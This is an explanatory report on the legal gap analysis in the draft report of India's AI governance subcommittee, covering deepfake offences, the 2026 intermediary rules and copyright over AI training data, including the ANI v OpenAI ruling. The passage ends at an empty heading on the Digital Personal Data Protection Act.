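# The Draft Report of India's AI Governance Subcommittee on Gaps in Existing Law

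## What was the draft report, and how did it look for gaps in the law?

The *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* is a draft policy report on artificial intelligence in India. A six-person subcommittee set up by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote it, and the ministry published it for public comment on 6 January 2025, fourteen months after setting up the subcommittee. India regulates AI only indirectly, by adapting general laws on computers, personal data, crime and copyright, according to *AI Governance in India* (Ojha 2026), a case study for a division of the ministry. The subcommittee examined how far those laws already deal with the harms of AI.

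The subcommittee used gap analysis, which compares known harms with existing legal provisions. It looked for harms that no provision covers, and for harms that are covered on paper but where the authorities cannot enforce the law. The subcommittee was fairly confident about deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that pass for a real person or event), but much less sure about copyright, bias and liability.

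### The subcommittee and the consultation

The founding documents are public because of a lawsuit over deepfakes, *Chaitanya Rohilla v. Union of India* (2024). The Delhi High Court had directed MeitY to report on its work on deepfakes, and the court's order of 21 November 2024 reproduces the ministry's memoranda.

On 25 September 2023 the ministry created an Advisory Group on an India-specific regulatory framework for AI, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Its tasks included drafting policies to balance innovation and regulation, and advising on "techno-legal" frameworks, in which technology helps to carry out legal rules. The group's subcommittee was later enthusiastic about this approach.

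A second memorandum, dated 9 November 2023, created the subcommittee. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired it. The other members were Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software products industry; Debjani Ghosh of NASSCOM, the technology industry's trade association; Hitesh Jain of the law firm Parinam Law Associates; and two MeitY officials, Notan Roy and Kavita Bhatia, who was the convener. Ravindran and Jain also sat on the Advisory Group. None of the six members represented a sectoral regulator, a consumer group, or authors and publishers, though the chair could co-opt other experts.

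The memorandum instructed the subcommittee to "perform a gap analysis" and to recommend how to develop a comprehensive framework of "guidelines and directives" for trustworthy and responsible AI, including self-assessment. The subcommittee had six weeks, until 21 December 2023, to produce a first draft. It is unclear whether it met that deadline. Eleven months after the deadline, the government's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the subcommittee had reported to the Advisory Group, which had passed the report to the government, and that the government was still examining it.

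When MeitY published the draft report, it gave the public three weeks to respond, until 27 January 2025. Stakeholders asked for more time, and the ministry extended the deadline to 27 February, according to Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*. On 19 March a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house of Parliament that the ministry had received over 100 suggestions, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI governance guidelines development completed*. MeitY's later *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. The ministry may have counted whole responses the first time and separate comments the second, but neither source explains the difference.

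A separate drafting committee wrote those guidelines, dated 5 November 2025 (the 2025 Guidelines). MeitY formed it in July 2025 to review the feedback and write a governance framework. Ravindran chaired both bodies. Ghosh, Sharma and Bhatia also served on both, but Jain and Roy served only on the subcommittee. The new members included Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, and Amlan Mohanty, a policy researcher. An annexure to the 2025 Guidelines gives a single list of terms of reference for both bodies, and the list does not mention a gap analysis. The 2023 memorandum is therefore better evidence of what the subcommittee had to do.

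### The laws under examination

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) is India's main statute on computer offences and online platforms. Its definition of a "computer resource" includes data and software as well as machines, so, as Ojha notes, the Act covers AI systems even though Parliament wrote it long before generative AI.

How the Act applies to AI depends largely on who counts as an intermediary. An intermediary is a body that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for others, or provides a service relating to those records. A typical example is a social network that hosts its users' videos. Section 79 gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which means they are not liable for other people's unlawful content if they meet certain conditions. The IT Rules of 2021 set out the care that intermediaries must take, and MeitY amended them in February 2026 to cover synthetic content.

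The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) is the general law on personal data. It restricts processing such data without consent and provides for a Data Protection Board to investigate misuse. In January 2025, the Act only loosely counted as "existing law". Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, a law-firm summary of the draft report, called the Act "upcoming", and Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, pointed out that the government had not yet set up the Board.

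The criminal code is the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023, which replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024. Its offences include cheating by personation, forgery and defamation, which apply whether or not AI is used. The Copyright Act, 1957 gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works. Section 52 lists exceptions, such as fair dealing for private or personal use, including research.

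### What the gap analysis contained

The subcommittee first set out principles for AI governance, drawing on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and those of Indian industry. They include transparency, accountability, safety, privacy and fairness. Rishikaa and Singh list eight principles, but the subcommittee counted seven in the concluding passage that appears in Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*.

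The draft report proposed three ways to put the principles into practice. Regulators should follow an AI system through its development, its deployment and its "diffusion", or long-term spread through society. They should consider all the parties together, from the people whose data a developer uses to the businesses and citizens who use the product. They should also supplement law with technology, for instance by giving participants digital identities so investigators can trace who did what. Fox Mandal's *Harm Mitigation as the Core Regulatory Principle for AI Governance*, another law-firm summary, mentions blockchain tracking and smart contracts among the possible tools.

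The gap analysis has three parts. The first and most substantial is about compliance with existing laws and their enforcement, and it covers deepfakes, cybersecurity, intellectual property and bias in turn.

The subcommittee saw enforcement as the problem for both deepfakes and cybersecurity. It found the law on deepfakes sufficient but saw a need for technical measures to detect and remove harmful material in time. India also had a body of cybersecurity rules, including directions from CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, that require organisations to report security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The subcommittee wanted this framework applied more strongly to AI systems.

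The draft report had more difficulty with intellectual property and bias. Rishikaa and Singh report that it called for legal clarity on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models, and asked the public how much human involvement should make someone the author of AI-generated material. On bias, it said India needed to understand whether current laws could deal with discrimination by AI systems, but it made no finding.

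The partial answer in the 2025 Guidelines shows why the question is hard. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, MeitY lists four statutes, which cover the rights of persons with disabilities, transgender persons, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the official categories for historically disadvantaged castes and tribal communities). The list includes no general anti-discrimination law, and none of the four statutes plainly covers a job applicant whom a screening tool marks down because of religion. Even where a statute applies, the list doesn't explain how a rejected candidate would find out that a model had treated them differently, let alone prove it.

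The subcommittee put off some questions altogether. According to Rishikaa and Singh, it wanted policy positions and the technology to develop before it proposed any governance mechanism for competition law, the definition of AI, safe harbour or training on copyrighted material. Copyright therefore appears both as an unclear point of law and as a policy choice for later.

The second part of the gap analysis covers transparency and responsibility across the AI ecosystem. The subcommittee thinks governance tends to work poorly when it focuses on only one group of actors, because several parties contribute to what an AI system does. Regulators also lack information about systems from private companies they don't currently deal with. The third part argues for a "whole-of-government" approach. Sectoral regulators have expertise that a central body would lack, but when each responds to AI separately,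 no one has a complete view.

Six recommendations followed:

1. MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser should set up a permanent inter-ministerial committee to coordinate AI governance, with outside experts as well as officials.
2. MeitY should house a Technical Secretariat to advise that committee and build up a picture of India's AI ecosystem.
3. The secretariat should run a database of AI incidents, as evidence of the harms that actually occur.
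4. It should seek voluntary commitments on transparency from industry.
5. It should examine whether technological measures can address AI risks.
6. A sub-group should work with MeitY on measures for the proposed Digital India Act, a possible successor to the IT Act.

Only the last of these concerns legislation, and it leaves the question to another group. The subcommittee's gap analysis had found the law unclear in at least two areas, but the subcommittee did not recommend a specific amendment to any statute.

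### Was existing law the right place to start?

The subcommittee reasoned that regulation "imposes costs on everyone", as quoted by Storyboard18, because it restricts what people may do and penalises violations. A risk of harm must be "real and specific" to justify that burden. On this view, it makes sense to check first whether a law already prohibits the conduct, since a second prohibition would add to the burden and might not provide any more protection.

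The subcommittee made minimising harm the core principle of regulation, but used "harm" in an unusually wide sense. It included the harm that people may hold back from innovating when the law is unclear or has a gap. This is reasonable, since a start-up that cannot tell whether its training data is lawful has a problem that inaction will not solve. But the wide meaning also makes the principle less useful as a guide. If an artist's lost income and a developer's abandoned product are both harms, the principle provides no way to weigh them and decide which the law should prevent.

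The demand for real and specific harm also creates a timing problem. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, objected that an incident database records damage after it has happened, whereas a risk assessment can take place before anyone deploys the system. It added that public bodies, which the subcommittee expected to report incidents, often buy their AI systems from others and may know little about how they work. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, a later white paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser's own office similarly describes legal enforcement as largely after the fact, and cautions that the IT Act and the DPDP Act were not designed for risks across AI's full lifecycle.

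Others doubted that much could be concluded from a law's existence. IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, argued that existing laws had already failed in the case of health data. The Centre for Internet & Society similarly described health care regulation as a field with many laws, guidelines and regulators that sometimes duplicate one another and sometimes make no reference to each other. In its survey from early 2024, 77 per cent of the health institutions and 64 per cent of the technology companies that responded said they audited or evaluated their privacy and security measures for data. The rest did not necessarily break any law, but the results suggest that safeguards were uneven well before the subcommittee's findings appeared.

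The Centre therefore wanted the work done in a different order, first mapping the central and state regulations that apply to AI, then assessing whether existing regulators have the capacity to use them, and only then turning to techno-legal tools. This seems the most useful of the objections because the Centre accepts starting from existing law and wants that approach carried through. If the main problem is enforcement, as the subcommittee believed for deepfakes and cybersecurity, then any shortage of staff, skills or powers in the enforcing bodies is part of the gap.

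The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), by contrast, argues that machine learning applications have been in use for about thirty years and that many of the concerns people attach to AI apply to digital technology generally. If so, it makes sense to look to existing law, but anyone searching for gaps specific to AI may mistake an old weakness for a new one.

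Sridhar, a legal academic in Chennai, welcomed much of the draft report but thought it mixed regulatory approaches that may not fit together. The report sets out broad principles, which Britain has combined with a non-statutory regime. It also includes techno-legal regulation, but does not make clear whether developers must build legal requirements into their systems or whether regulators merely get better tools. It discusses both licensing particular entities and regulating particular activities, and the subcommittee prefers to begin with activities. The subcommittee did not say which legal instrument should put any of this into effect, and it relied heavily on voluntary commitments, which in Sridhar's view create no effective obligations towards citizens. She also called the use of personal data to train AI models "a big miss", because the report mentioned data protection law only briefly,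 under cybersecurity.

The subcommittee's mandate included a framework of guidelines and directives, so choosing an instrument was within its remit, even if a gap analysis alone need not do so. Its analysis also proved too incomplete for its successors. In the action plan of the 2025 Guidelines, MeitY lists a regulatory gap analysis among the short-term tasks, to be followed by proposals for legal amendments.

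## Does existing law reach deepfakes and other malicious synthetic media?

The subcommittee thought existing law covers deepfakes and other malicious synthetic media, and saw the weakness in detecting and removing them. Rishikaa and Singh report that it relied on the IT Act and the criminal code. USISPF, a business group that promotes trade between the United States and India, adds the law on child sexual offences to the list in its *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

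### The offences

A compliance company's summary, Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines*, lists most of the provisions.

Section 66D of the IT Act punishes cheating by personation through a computer or communication device. The criminal code defines cheating narrowly, so impersonation alone is not enough. The offender must deceive someone, and the deception must lead the victim either to hand over property (or let someone keep it) or to do something they would not otherwise have done that harms them, or is likely to harm them, in body, mind, reputation or property.

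Section 66E covers anyone who knowingly captures, publishes or transmits an image of a person's private area without consent, in circumstances where that person could expect privacy. Section 67 covers publishing or transmitting obscene material, section 67A covers material showing sexually explicit acts, and section 67B covers sexual material depicting children. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers on the law, lists maximum prison terms of three years under sections 66D and 66E, and five years for a first offence under sections 67A and 67B.

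Unlike its neighbouring sections, Section 67B also punishes people who create or download the material. The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 supports it, because since 2019 that Act's definition of child pornography has included computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child. The subcommittee's finding is strongest here, since the law already mentions synthetic images.

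Lexplosion lists the criminal code's offences of cheating by personation, forgery and defamation by their old section numbers (419, 465 and 499), which are now 319, 336 and 356.

### Three deepfakes

Suppose someone puts a woman's face on a pornographic video and posts it. Section 67A applies if the video shows a sexual act, and section 67 may apply if it shows only nudity. It makes no difference that the video is fake. Section 66E is less certain to apply, although it seems the most natural fit. Its definitions refer to filming and to places where people expect to undress in private, but the body in a face-swapped video belongs to another performer or to nobody. A court might read the section broadly, but a prosecutor who can use section 67A has little reason to rely on that.

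One drawback of relying on obscenity law is that the offence does not depend on whether the woman consented. It also covers only publishing or transmitting the video, so a person who makes one and keeps it commits no offence under section 67 or 67A. But most of the harm comes from circulation, and the subcommittee was right that circulating these videos is already an offence and that the problem is speed. The IT Rules already required platforms to remove such images within 24 hours of a complaint, but a video can spread widely in that time.

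Using a cloned voice to obtain money is easier to classify. If a caller who sounds like a woman's son says he has had an accident and persuades her to transfer ₹50,000, the caller has cheated by personation under both the IT Act and the criminal code. The caller is hard to find, though, because he may be using someone else's SIM card and bank account. Faster takedown would not help, because no platform hosted the call and it ended before anyone could complain.

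IT for Change argued in its submission that the listed offences do not cover some deepfakes. For example, a realistic fabricated video might show a state's chief minister announcing an end to free electricity for farmers. The video is not sexual. It impersonates the minister, but nobody hands over property, and viewers who believe it do not act to their own harm. There is therefore no cheating, and section 66D does not apply.

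Forgery looks more promising, because it covers false electronic records and an intent to injure the public. But the code defines a false record largely by its origin. The forger must act dishonestly or fraudulently, and must intend people to believe that the record comes from someone who did not make or authorise it. The video misrepresents what the minister said, which is not quite the same as misrepresenting who made the recording. A prosecutor would have a better case if the forger had added a news channel's logo or imitated an official broadcast.

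Under the code, an imputation defames the minister only if it harms his reputation by lowering his character or standing in the eyes of others. An invented religious slur would probably qualify. An invented electricity policy might lose him votes without defaming him, and a flattering fake would not defame him.

Election law also has gaps. The criminal code punishes false statements of fact intended to affect an election, but only if they concern a candidate's personal character or conduct, and the penalty is a fine. The Representation of the People Act, 1951 treats similar statements as a corrupt practice, for which a court can set aside an election. It also covers false statements about whether someone is standing or has withdrawn. But it applies only if the publisher is a candidate, a candidate's agent, or someone acting with the consent of either. Neither provision covers a false policy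 announcement posted by an unconnected supporter, or one posted two years before an election.

IT for Change is therefore right, although the gap is fairly small, because other offences cover speeches that promote hatred between communities or spread public alarm. The law mostly leaves out deceptive material about policy, material about people who are not candidates, and flattering fakes. It is debatable whether criminal law should cover these, since an offence broad enough to cover every false clip of a politician could also cover a good deal of parody.

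Removal is easier to justify than prosecution, and the rules on removal already covered more than the criminal offences did. The 24-hour rule applied to impersonation and morphed images without requiring proof of cheating, so the minister could have complained to a platform and had the video removed even if its maker had committed no crime.

### Identifiers, watermarks and detection

To speed up detection, the subcommittee suggested giving participants unique, immutable identifiers and watermarking content throughout its lifecycle. If the tool that made a video and the account that first posted it both left a permanent mark, an investigator could trace the video back to both.

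Identifiers only work on people who use the system. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a private computer doesn't have to attach an identifier, and a fraudster can post through a stolen account. A system that closed these loopholes would also make it harder for whistleblowers and satirists to stay anonymous.

Some watermarks are easier to remove than others. Cropping can remove a visible label, and a screenshot usually loses metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file. Marks hidden in the pixels or sound survive more copying, but a determined attacker can damage or imitate them. A video without a watermark may therefore still be fake, and a watermark only indicates how a video was made, not whether it is harmful. Ambasta (2026) argues that Indian law should treat deliberate watermark removal as a wrong in itself, without waiting for a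 later harm such as fraud. Investigators could then bring a charge for the removal alone, though they would still have to find the person responsible.

MeitY's 2025 Guidelines named deepfakes among the risks of AI but did not settle whether existing law covers them. They left content authentication (establishing where a piece of media came from) to standards that others had yet to develop.

Government detection tools were also at an early stage when the subcommittee's draft was awaiting publication. The Delhi High Court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) reproduces a status report in which MeitY described a project on fake speech, with a budget of about ₹4.8 million, and software for detecting fake images and video. The software had a web version in testing and an offline version, FakeCheck, which the developers had shared with selected police agencies for feedback. This supports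 the subcommittee's view that detection was the weak point, and suggests that the police could not yet rely on the technical measures the subcommittee had in mind.

### The Delhi High Court case

Chaitanya Rohilla filed his petition in 2023, and the court heard it together with a 2024 petition by Rajat Sharma, a television journalist. They complained that delays in detecting and removing deepfakes were causing the public immense hardship. On 20 November 2024, the day before a hearing, MeitY set up a committee on deepfakes. Its nine members were officials from the ministry and the national cybercrime centre, representatives of technical and industry bodies, a legal representative, and the subcommittee's chair, Ravindran.

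The court found merit in the petitioners' arguments. It told the government to name the committee's nominees within a week. The committee had to study foreign law, including the European Union's, and hear from platforms, telecoms companies, victims, and websites that provide deepfakes. The judges wanted a report within three months if possible, and listed the case for 24 March 2025.

MeitY later gave the court another status report. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*, a summary by a coaching institute for civil service candidates, the status report raised concerns about deepfakes of women during state elections and about AI-driven scams. It pointed to a need for better enforcement rather than new laws, much as the subcommittee had. But it noted that deepfakes had no uniform definition, a gap that better enforcement alone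 could not fill.

### The rules of February 2026

MeitY introduced the definition in its *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, issued on 10 February 2026 under its rule-making power in the IT Act. The rules took effect on 20 February. The notification does not mention the court case or the deepfake committee.

The 2026 amendment rules regulate "synthetically generated information", which is audio or visual material that someone creates or alters with a computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. The definition excludes AI-written text but includes cloned voices, as *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on the government information portal Vikaspedia, confirms. The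 rules exempt routine editing that does not change the meaning, good-faith documents and teaching materials, and improvements to accessibility or translation.

An intermediary whose service can create or spread such material must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful examples. It must label lawful material prominently or, for audio, put a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. The identifier points to the computer system that made the content, not to the user, so the ministry adopted only part of the subcommittee's suggestion.

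Before a user's post appears, large social networks must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. They must now use technology to find depictions of rape and child abuse and copies of material they have already removed, which they previously had only to "endeavour" to do.

The ministry also shortened the time limits, which apply to unlawful content whether or not anyone used AI to make it:

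| What the intermediary receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or reasoned government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint by or for the person shown, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

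Some newspapers later reported these limits as a plan. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described them on 6 August as draft amendments out for public consultation, and Singh (2026) made the same mistake a day later in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. The three-hour limit had been law for more than five months, and Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026) had reported it on the day of the notification. The official statement behind the August stories dated the amendments to 10 February, according to ThePrint's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026). SpicyIP's *Old Rule New Amnesia* (2026) explains that the ministry had only restated the rules in press releases on 22 July and 6 August.

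The August statement did give an update on enforcement. It named two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, and a portal called SAHYOG that centralises removal notices, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS.

### Better enforcement or new law?

The shorter time limits fit the subcommittee's diagnosis well, since they create no new offence. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself uses the same complaint procedure as before, but the platform now has two hours to act instead of 24.

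The labelling duties are harder to describe as enforcement of existing law, because they apply to content that breaks no law. If a company advertises with a realistic virtual presenter, the tool it uses must now label the video, even though the company has defrauded and defamed nobody. The subcommittee had treated watermarking as a technical measure to support existing law, but the ministry needed a new legal duty to make companies adopt it.

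The rules may also cover the fabricated speech. They require intermediaries to block synthetic media that violates any law, and state that this "includes" material that falsely depicts what a person said in a way likely to deceive. MeitY's questions and answers give the example of deepfakes of people saying things they never said. On that reading, an AI video tool must try to prevent the chief minister's false announcement even though its maker may have committed no offence. A narrower reading would limit the list to material that some other law already prohibits, which would leave the video outside the rules. The ministry's reading fills the gap that IT for Change identified, but leaves the rules open to challenge over whether a ministry can prohibit by rule what Parliament has not made unlawful.

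WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, warned that the draft of these rules could cover AI-assisted editing, captioning and translation, and that platforms might over-comply by removing such work. The draft also required labels to cover 10 per cent of the image. The ministry dropped that figure and added the exceptions for editing and translation, which meets much of the objection. It added no exception for satire. Obvious satire should be safe because it is unlikely to deceive, but a dry parody might fool enough people to be at risk.

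The deadlines make this risk worse. Singh expects platforms to rely more on automated systems, which may remove parody and political commentary, and points out that users have little chance to contest an order before the content disappears. The rules also encourage removal, because an intermediary that removes content in compliance with them keeps its safe harbour, while one that knowingly leaves unlawful content up may lose it. When a moderator is unsure and has two hours to decide, removing the content is therefore safer for the platform.

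Feasibility is another problem. Checking users' declarations before publication requires detectors that work on compressed and edited clips in many languages, although the rules require only "reasonable and proportionate" measures. The takedown limits apply to intermediaries of every size, and Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a law firm's analysis, counts web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces among them. A small host may have no staff on duty overnight. Companies had ten days to prepare, and MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected the notification's references to the criminal code on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect. According to SpicyIP, the press reported in March that the government was considering a further cut in the takedown limit, from three hours to one.

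## Does existing law settle what data may be used to train AI?

Existing law does not yet settle what data may be used to train AI. The subcommittee read a clause of the Copyright Act as leaving very little room to train on copyrighted works without permission. In July 2026, a Delhi High Court judge provisionally read the same clause the opposite way in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), and both sides have challenged parts of the ruling. The subcommittee hardly discussed training on personal data, and the main duties in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act are not yet in force.

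### Copying during training

The developer of a language model first collects hundreds of billions of words, many of them from web pages copied by automated programs called crawlers. The developer filters the text for quality and safety, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a number. Software then turns the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. During training, the model repeatedly predicts missing words, and the software compares each prediction with the original text and adjusts the model to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions.

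The clearest copying therefore happens early, when the developer stores an article on its own servers. The finished model consists of numerical weights, and lawyers disagree about how far those weights contain a copy of the article.

Section 14 of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it, which includes storing it electronically. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the section does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage. A developer who deletes a stored work after training has still reproduced it. Section 14 also covers translation, adaptation and communication to the public, but these rights matter more for what a model produces than for how it is trained. For example, ANI, the news agency that sued OpenAI, complained about ChatGPT's use of an interview that ANI had translated from Hindi.

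### How narrow is fair dealing?

Since training involves reproduction, a developer without permission needs an exception. The most relevant is section 52(1)(a)(i), which allows fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". The subcommittee called its scope "extremely narrow", in a passage the Centre for Internet & Society quotes in its submission. It thought the clause could cover only non-profit research for private or personal use that does not compete with the original work, which excludes commercial research and even non-profit research by institutions. On this reading, both OpenAI and an Indian university would need permission to train a language model on newspaper articles.

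The draft report calls for legal clarity, but if the exception is that narrow, the law is already fairly clear, and the remaining question is whether Parliament should change it.

The Centre for Internet & Society gave two reasons for doubting the subcommittee's reading. First, training may be a "non-expressive" use, because developers use an article to extract statistical patterns in language rather than to enjoy the way its author expresses something. The Centre thought it premature to presume that such use infringes copyright. Second, fair dealing is more open-ended than most exceptions in section 52, which describe specific situations, such as a teacher copying a work during a lesson.

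The second argument is stronger. Section 14 covers electronic storage whatever its purpose, so storing a work for a non-expressive purpose still seems to be reproduction. But the fair dealing clause does not contain the words "commercial" or "institutional", and Parliament has widened it twice. The 1957 clause covered "research or private study". Parliament changed this to "private use, including research" in 1994, explaining that too narrow a reading might lead to harassment of the public, and added "personal" use in 2012. Parliament wrote "non-commercial" elsewhere in section 52 when it wanted that limit.

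### *ANI v OpenAI*

ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked for an interim injunction to stop it from storing or using ANI's content while the case continued. At the first hearing, on 19 November 2024, the court framed four questions. Justice Amit Bansal answered them provisionally on 24 July 2026.

| Question | Provisional answer |
|---|---|
| Does storing ANI's material to train ChatGPT infringe its copyright? | No, because fair dealing protects the storage |
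| Does using the material to answer users infringe its copyright? | No, on the examples ANI gave |
| Does OpenAI's use qualify under section 52? | Yes |
| Can Indian courts hear the case when the servers are in the United States? | Yes |

The judge first held that storing articles for a commercial purpose could qualify, because the clause does not exclude it. He also held that "private" use could include use by a company, since otherwise the word would add nothing to "personal". OpenAI kept the articles in a system the public could not access. The judge counted machine learning as "research", on the principle that courts should read old statutes in light of new technology.

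He then considered fairness and found no evidence that OpenAI used the stored works for anything except training, or that ANI had lost subscribers or market share. ChatGPT performs many tasks and gives only summaries or snippets of news, so he did not see it as a substitute for ANI's articles. He also thought the technology had considerable public benefits.

This contradicts the subcommittee's reading, but the ruling is narrower than it may appear. ANI's examples were articles published after the training cut-off dates the court recorded for two OpenAI models, April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o, so they could not show that the models had memorised ANI's work. ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from the web when ANI asked its questions. The judge left the question of memorisation for trial, and considered fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at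 least temporarily. As Intepat points out, he did not decide whether fair dealing protects training on pirated books or paywalled articles, since ANI's material was freely available on its website.

Some of the reasoning is also open to attack. The judge declined to separate training from ChatGPT's answers to users in India when he found that Indian law applied, but treated training as an internal process when he found that the use was private. These are different legal questions, so the two positions may be compatible, but ANI could fairly ask why the public product matters to only one of them. The judge also accepted that the American four-factor fair use test does not apply in India, but relied on three American rulings to decide whether ChatGPT competes with ANI.

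Canadian law supports his approach more directly. Geist (2026) traces the ruling's treatment of fair dealing to *CCH*, a 2004 Canadian Supreme Court decision which held that lawyers who do research for paying clients are still doing research. The Canadian provision closely resembles India's, but a lawyer copying a judgment for one client is very different from a company copying much of the web.

ANI has appealed to a two-judge bench. It argues that India's fair dealing exceptions are narrower than American fair use and that large-scale commercial exploitation does not qualify under them as "private or personal use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

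OpenAI won, but it has challenged the ruling too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI Training* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the company asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad. The July judgment had treated storage in the United States as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India. Arul George Scaria, one of two independent experts assisting the court, had agreed with OpenAI on this point. If the appeal judges also agree, foreign developers could train abroad without being subject to the Copyright Act, while Indian companies that train at home would still depend on fair dealing.

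The court listed the appeals for 5 December 2026. The July findings do not bind the judge who tries the case, but SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) observes that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have more influence than their formal status suggests.

### An exception or a compulsory licence?

While the case was pending, two government committees reached different views on what the law should be. In the 2025 Guidelines, MeitY's committee favoured a balanced approach that enables text and data mining, which means copying works for computer analysis. Countries such as Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that allow this without the owner's permission.

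The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which administers the Copyright Act, had its own committee. In a December 2025 working paper, the committee's majority rejected such an exception because creators would receive nothing. The majority was also unpersuaded by an exception that let owners opt out, because small creators may not know how to opt out or be able to check whether developers comply.

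The majority proposed a mandatory blanket licence instead. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties once they commercialised their systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate as a share of revenue, and the courts could review it. A single body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and pass it on to creators through organisations representing each type of work.

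NASSCOM dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception for both commercial and non-commercial developers with lawful access to the works. Under its proposal, owners could opt out through machine-readable notices on public websites, or through contracts for material that is not public. NASSCOM had also been represented on MeitY's subcommittee, which had read the existing exception narrowly. The two positions are consistent, because a developer who thinks current law forbids training has good reason to want a new exception.

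The licence would save developers from negotiating with millions of owners, but a newspaper could not withhold its archive from a company building a rival news product. Dividing the money would also be difficult, because nobody can reliably measure how much one article contributed to a model. If a developer earned ₹1 billion and the rate were 1 per cent, sharing the resulting ₹10 million equally among ten million works would give each ₹1. A formula based on readership or sales would pay popular authors more, but it would be a poor measure of whose work was useful in training.

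Thyagarajan writes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the working paper did not decide whether training already counts as fair dealing. Sudheendra notes in *ANI v OpenAI* that it also left open whether training infringes copyright. The July ruling makes that omission more important. If fair dealing protects training, developers do not need a licence, and to make them pay, Parliament would have to narrow the exception or create a separate payment obligation.

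Justice Bansal also remarked that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from multiple sources. This is a reason to worry about individual negotiations, but it is a weak objection to the DPIIT proposal, under which a developer would have only one licence. Some developers also already license content individually. ANI told the court that OpenAI had agreements with the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and Condé Nast, and ANI itself had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million.

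### Who owns the output?

The subcommittee also asked for views on how much human input makes AI output copyrightable. The Centre for Internet & Society supported a public consultation but did not propose a threshold.

Section 2(d)(vi) of the Copyright Act defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". This was easy enough to apply when someone used software to draw a chart. With a generative model, the author seems most likely to be the user who writes the prompt, but the developer arguably also causes the work to be created.

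A work must also be original. In *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008), the Supreme Court required skill and judgment with at least a minimal degree of creativity. A person who types "a sunset over Mumbai" and accepts the first image has contributed very little. Someone who tries fifty prompts, combines parts of several images and repaints the sky has a much better claim, at least to the selection and the changes. Neither the Act nor the *Modak* test settles where copyright begins between these two cases, so the subcommittee was right to see a gap. DPIIT's committee left this question for a second part of its working paper.

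### Personal data and the cybersecurity discussion

Unlike copyright, which protects authors' works, data protection law protects the people whom data describes. The draft report cites India's Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act mainly for its duty to keep personal data secure, and does so alongside CERT-In's rules on cybersecurity incidents.

The cybersecurity finding has a reasonable basis, because CERT-In's 2022 directions specifically list attacks on AI and machine learning systems among the incidents that organisations must report. But the directions depend on the IT Act, which the government has considered replacing with the Digital India Act. The Centre for Internet & Society pointed out that the subcommittee would have to revisit its cybersecurity analysis if that happened. In January 2025 MeitY's top official said the ministry was in no hurry to pursue the new law.

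Security is only part of data protection, however, because a company can protect its training data well and still have had no right to collect it. Sridhar, who objected to the draft report's silence on such training, also noted that Parliament had removed provisions from the data protection law that would have recognised certain technology-based harms.

### What the DPDP Act would require

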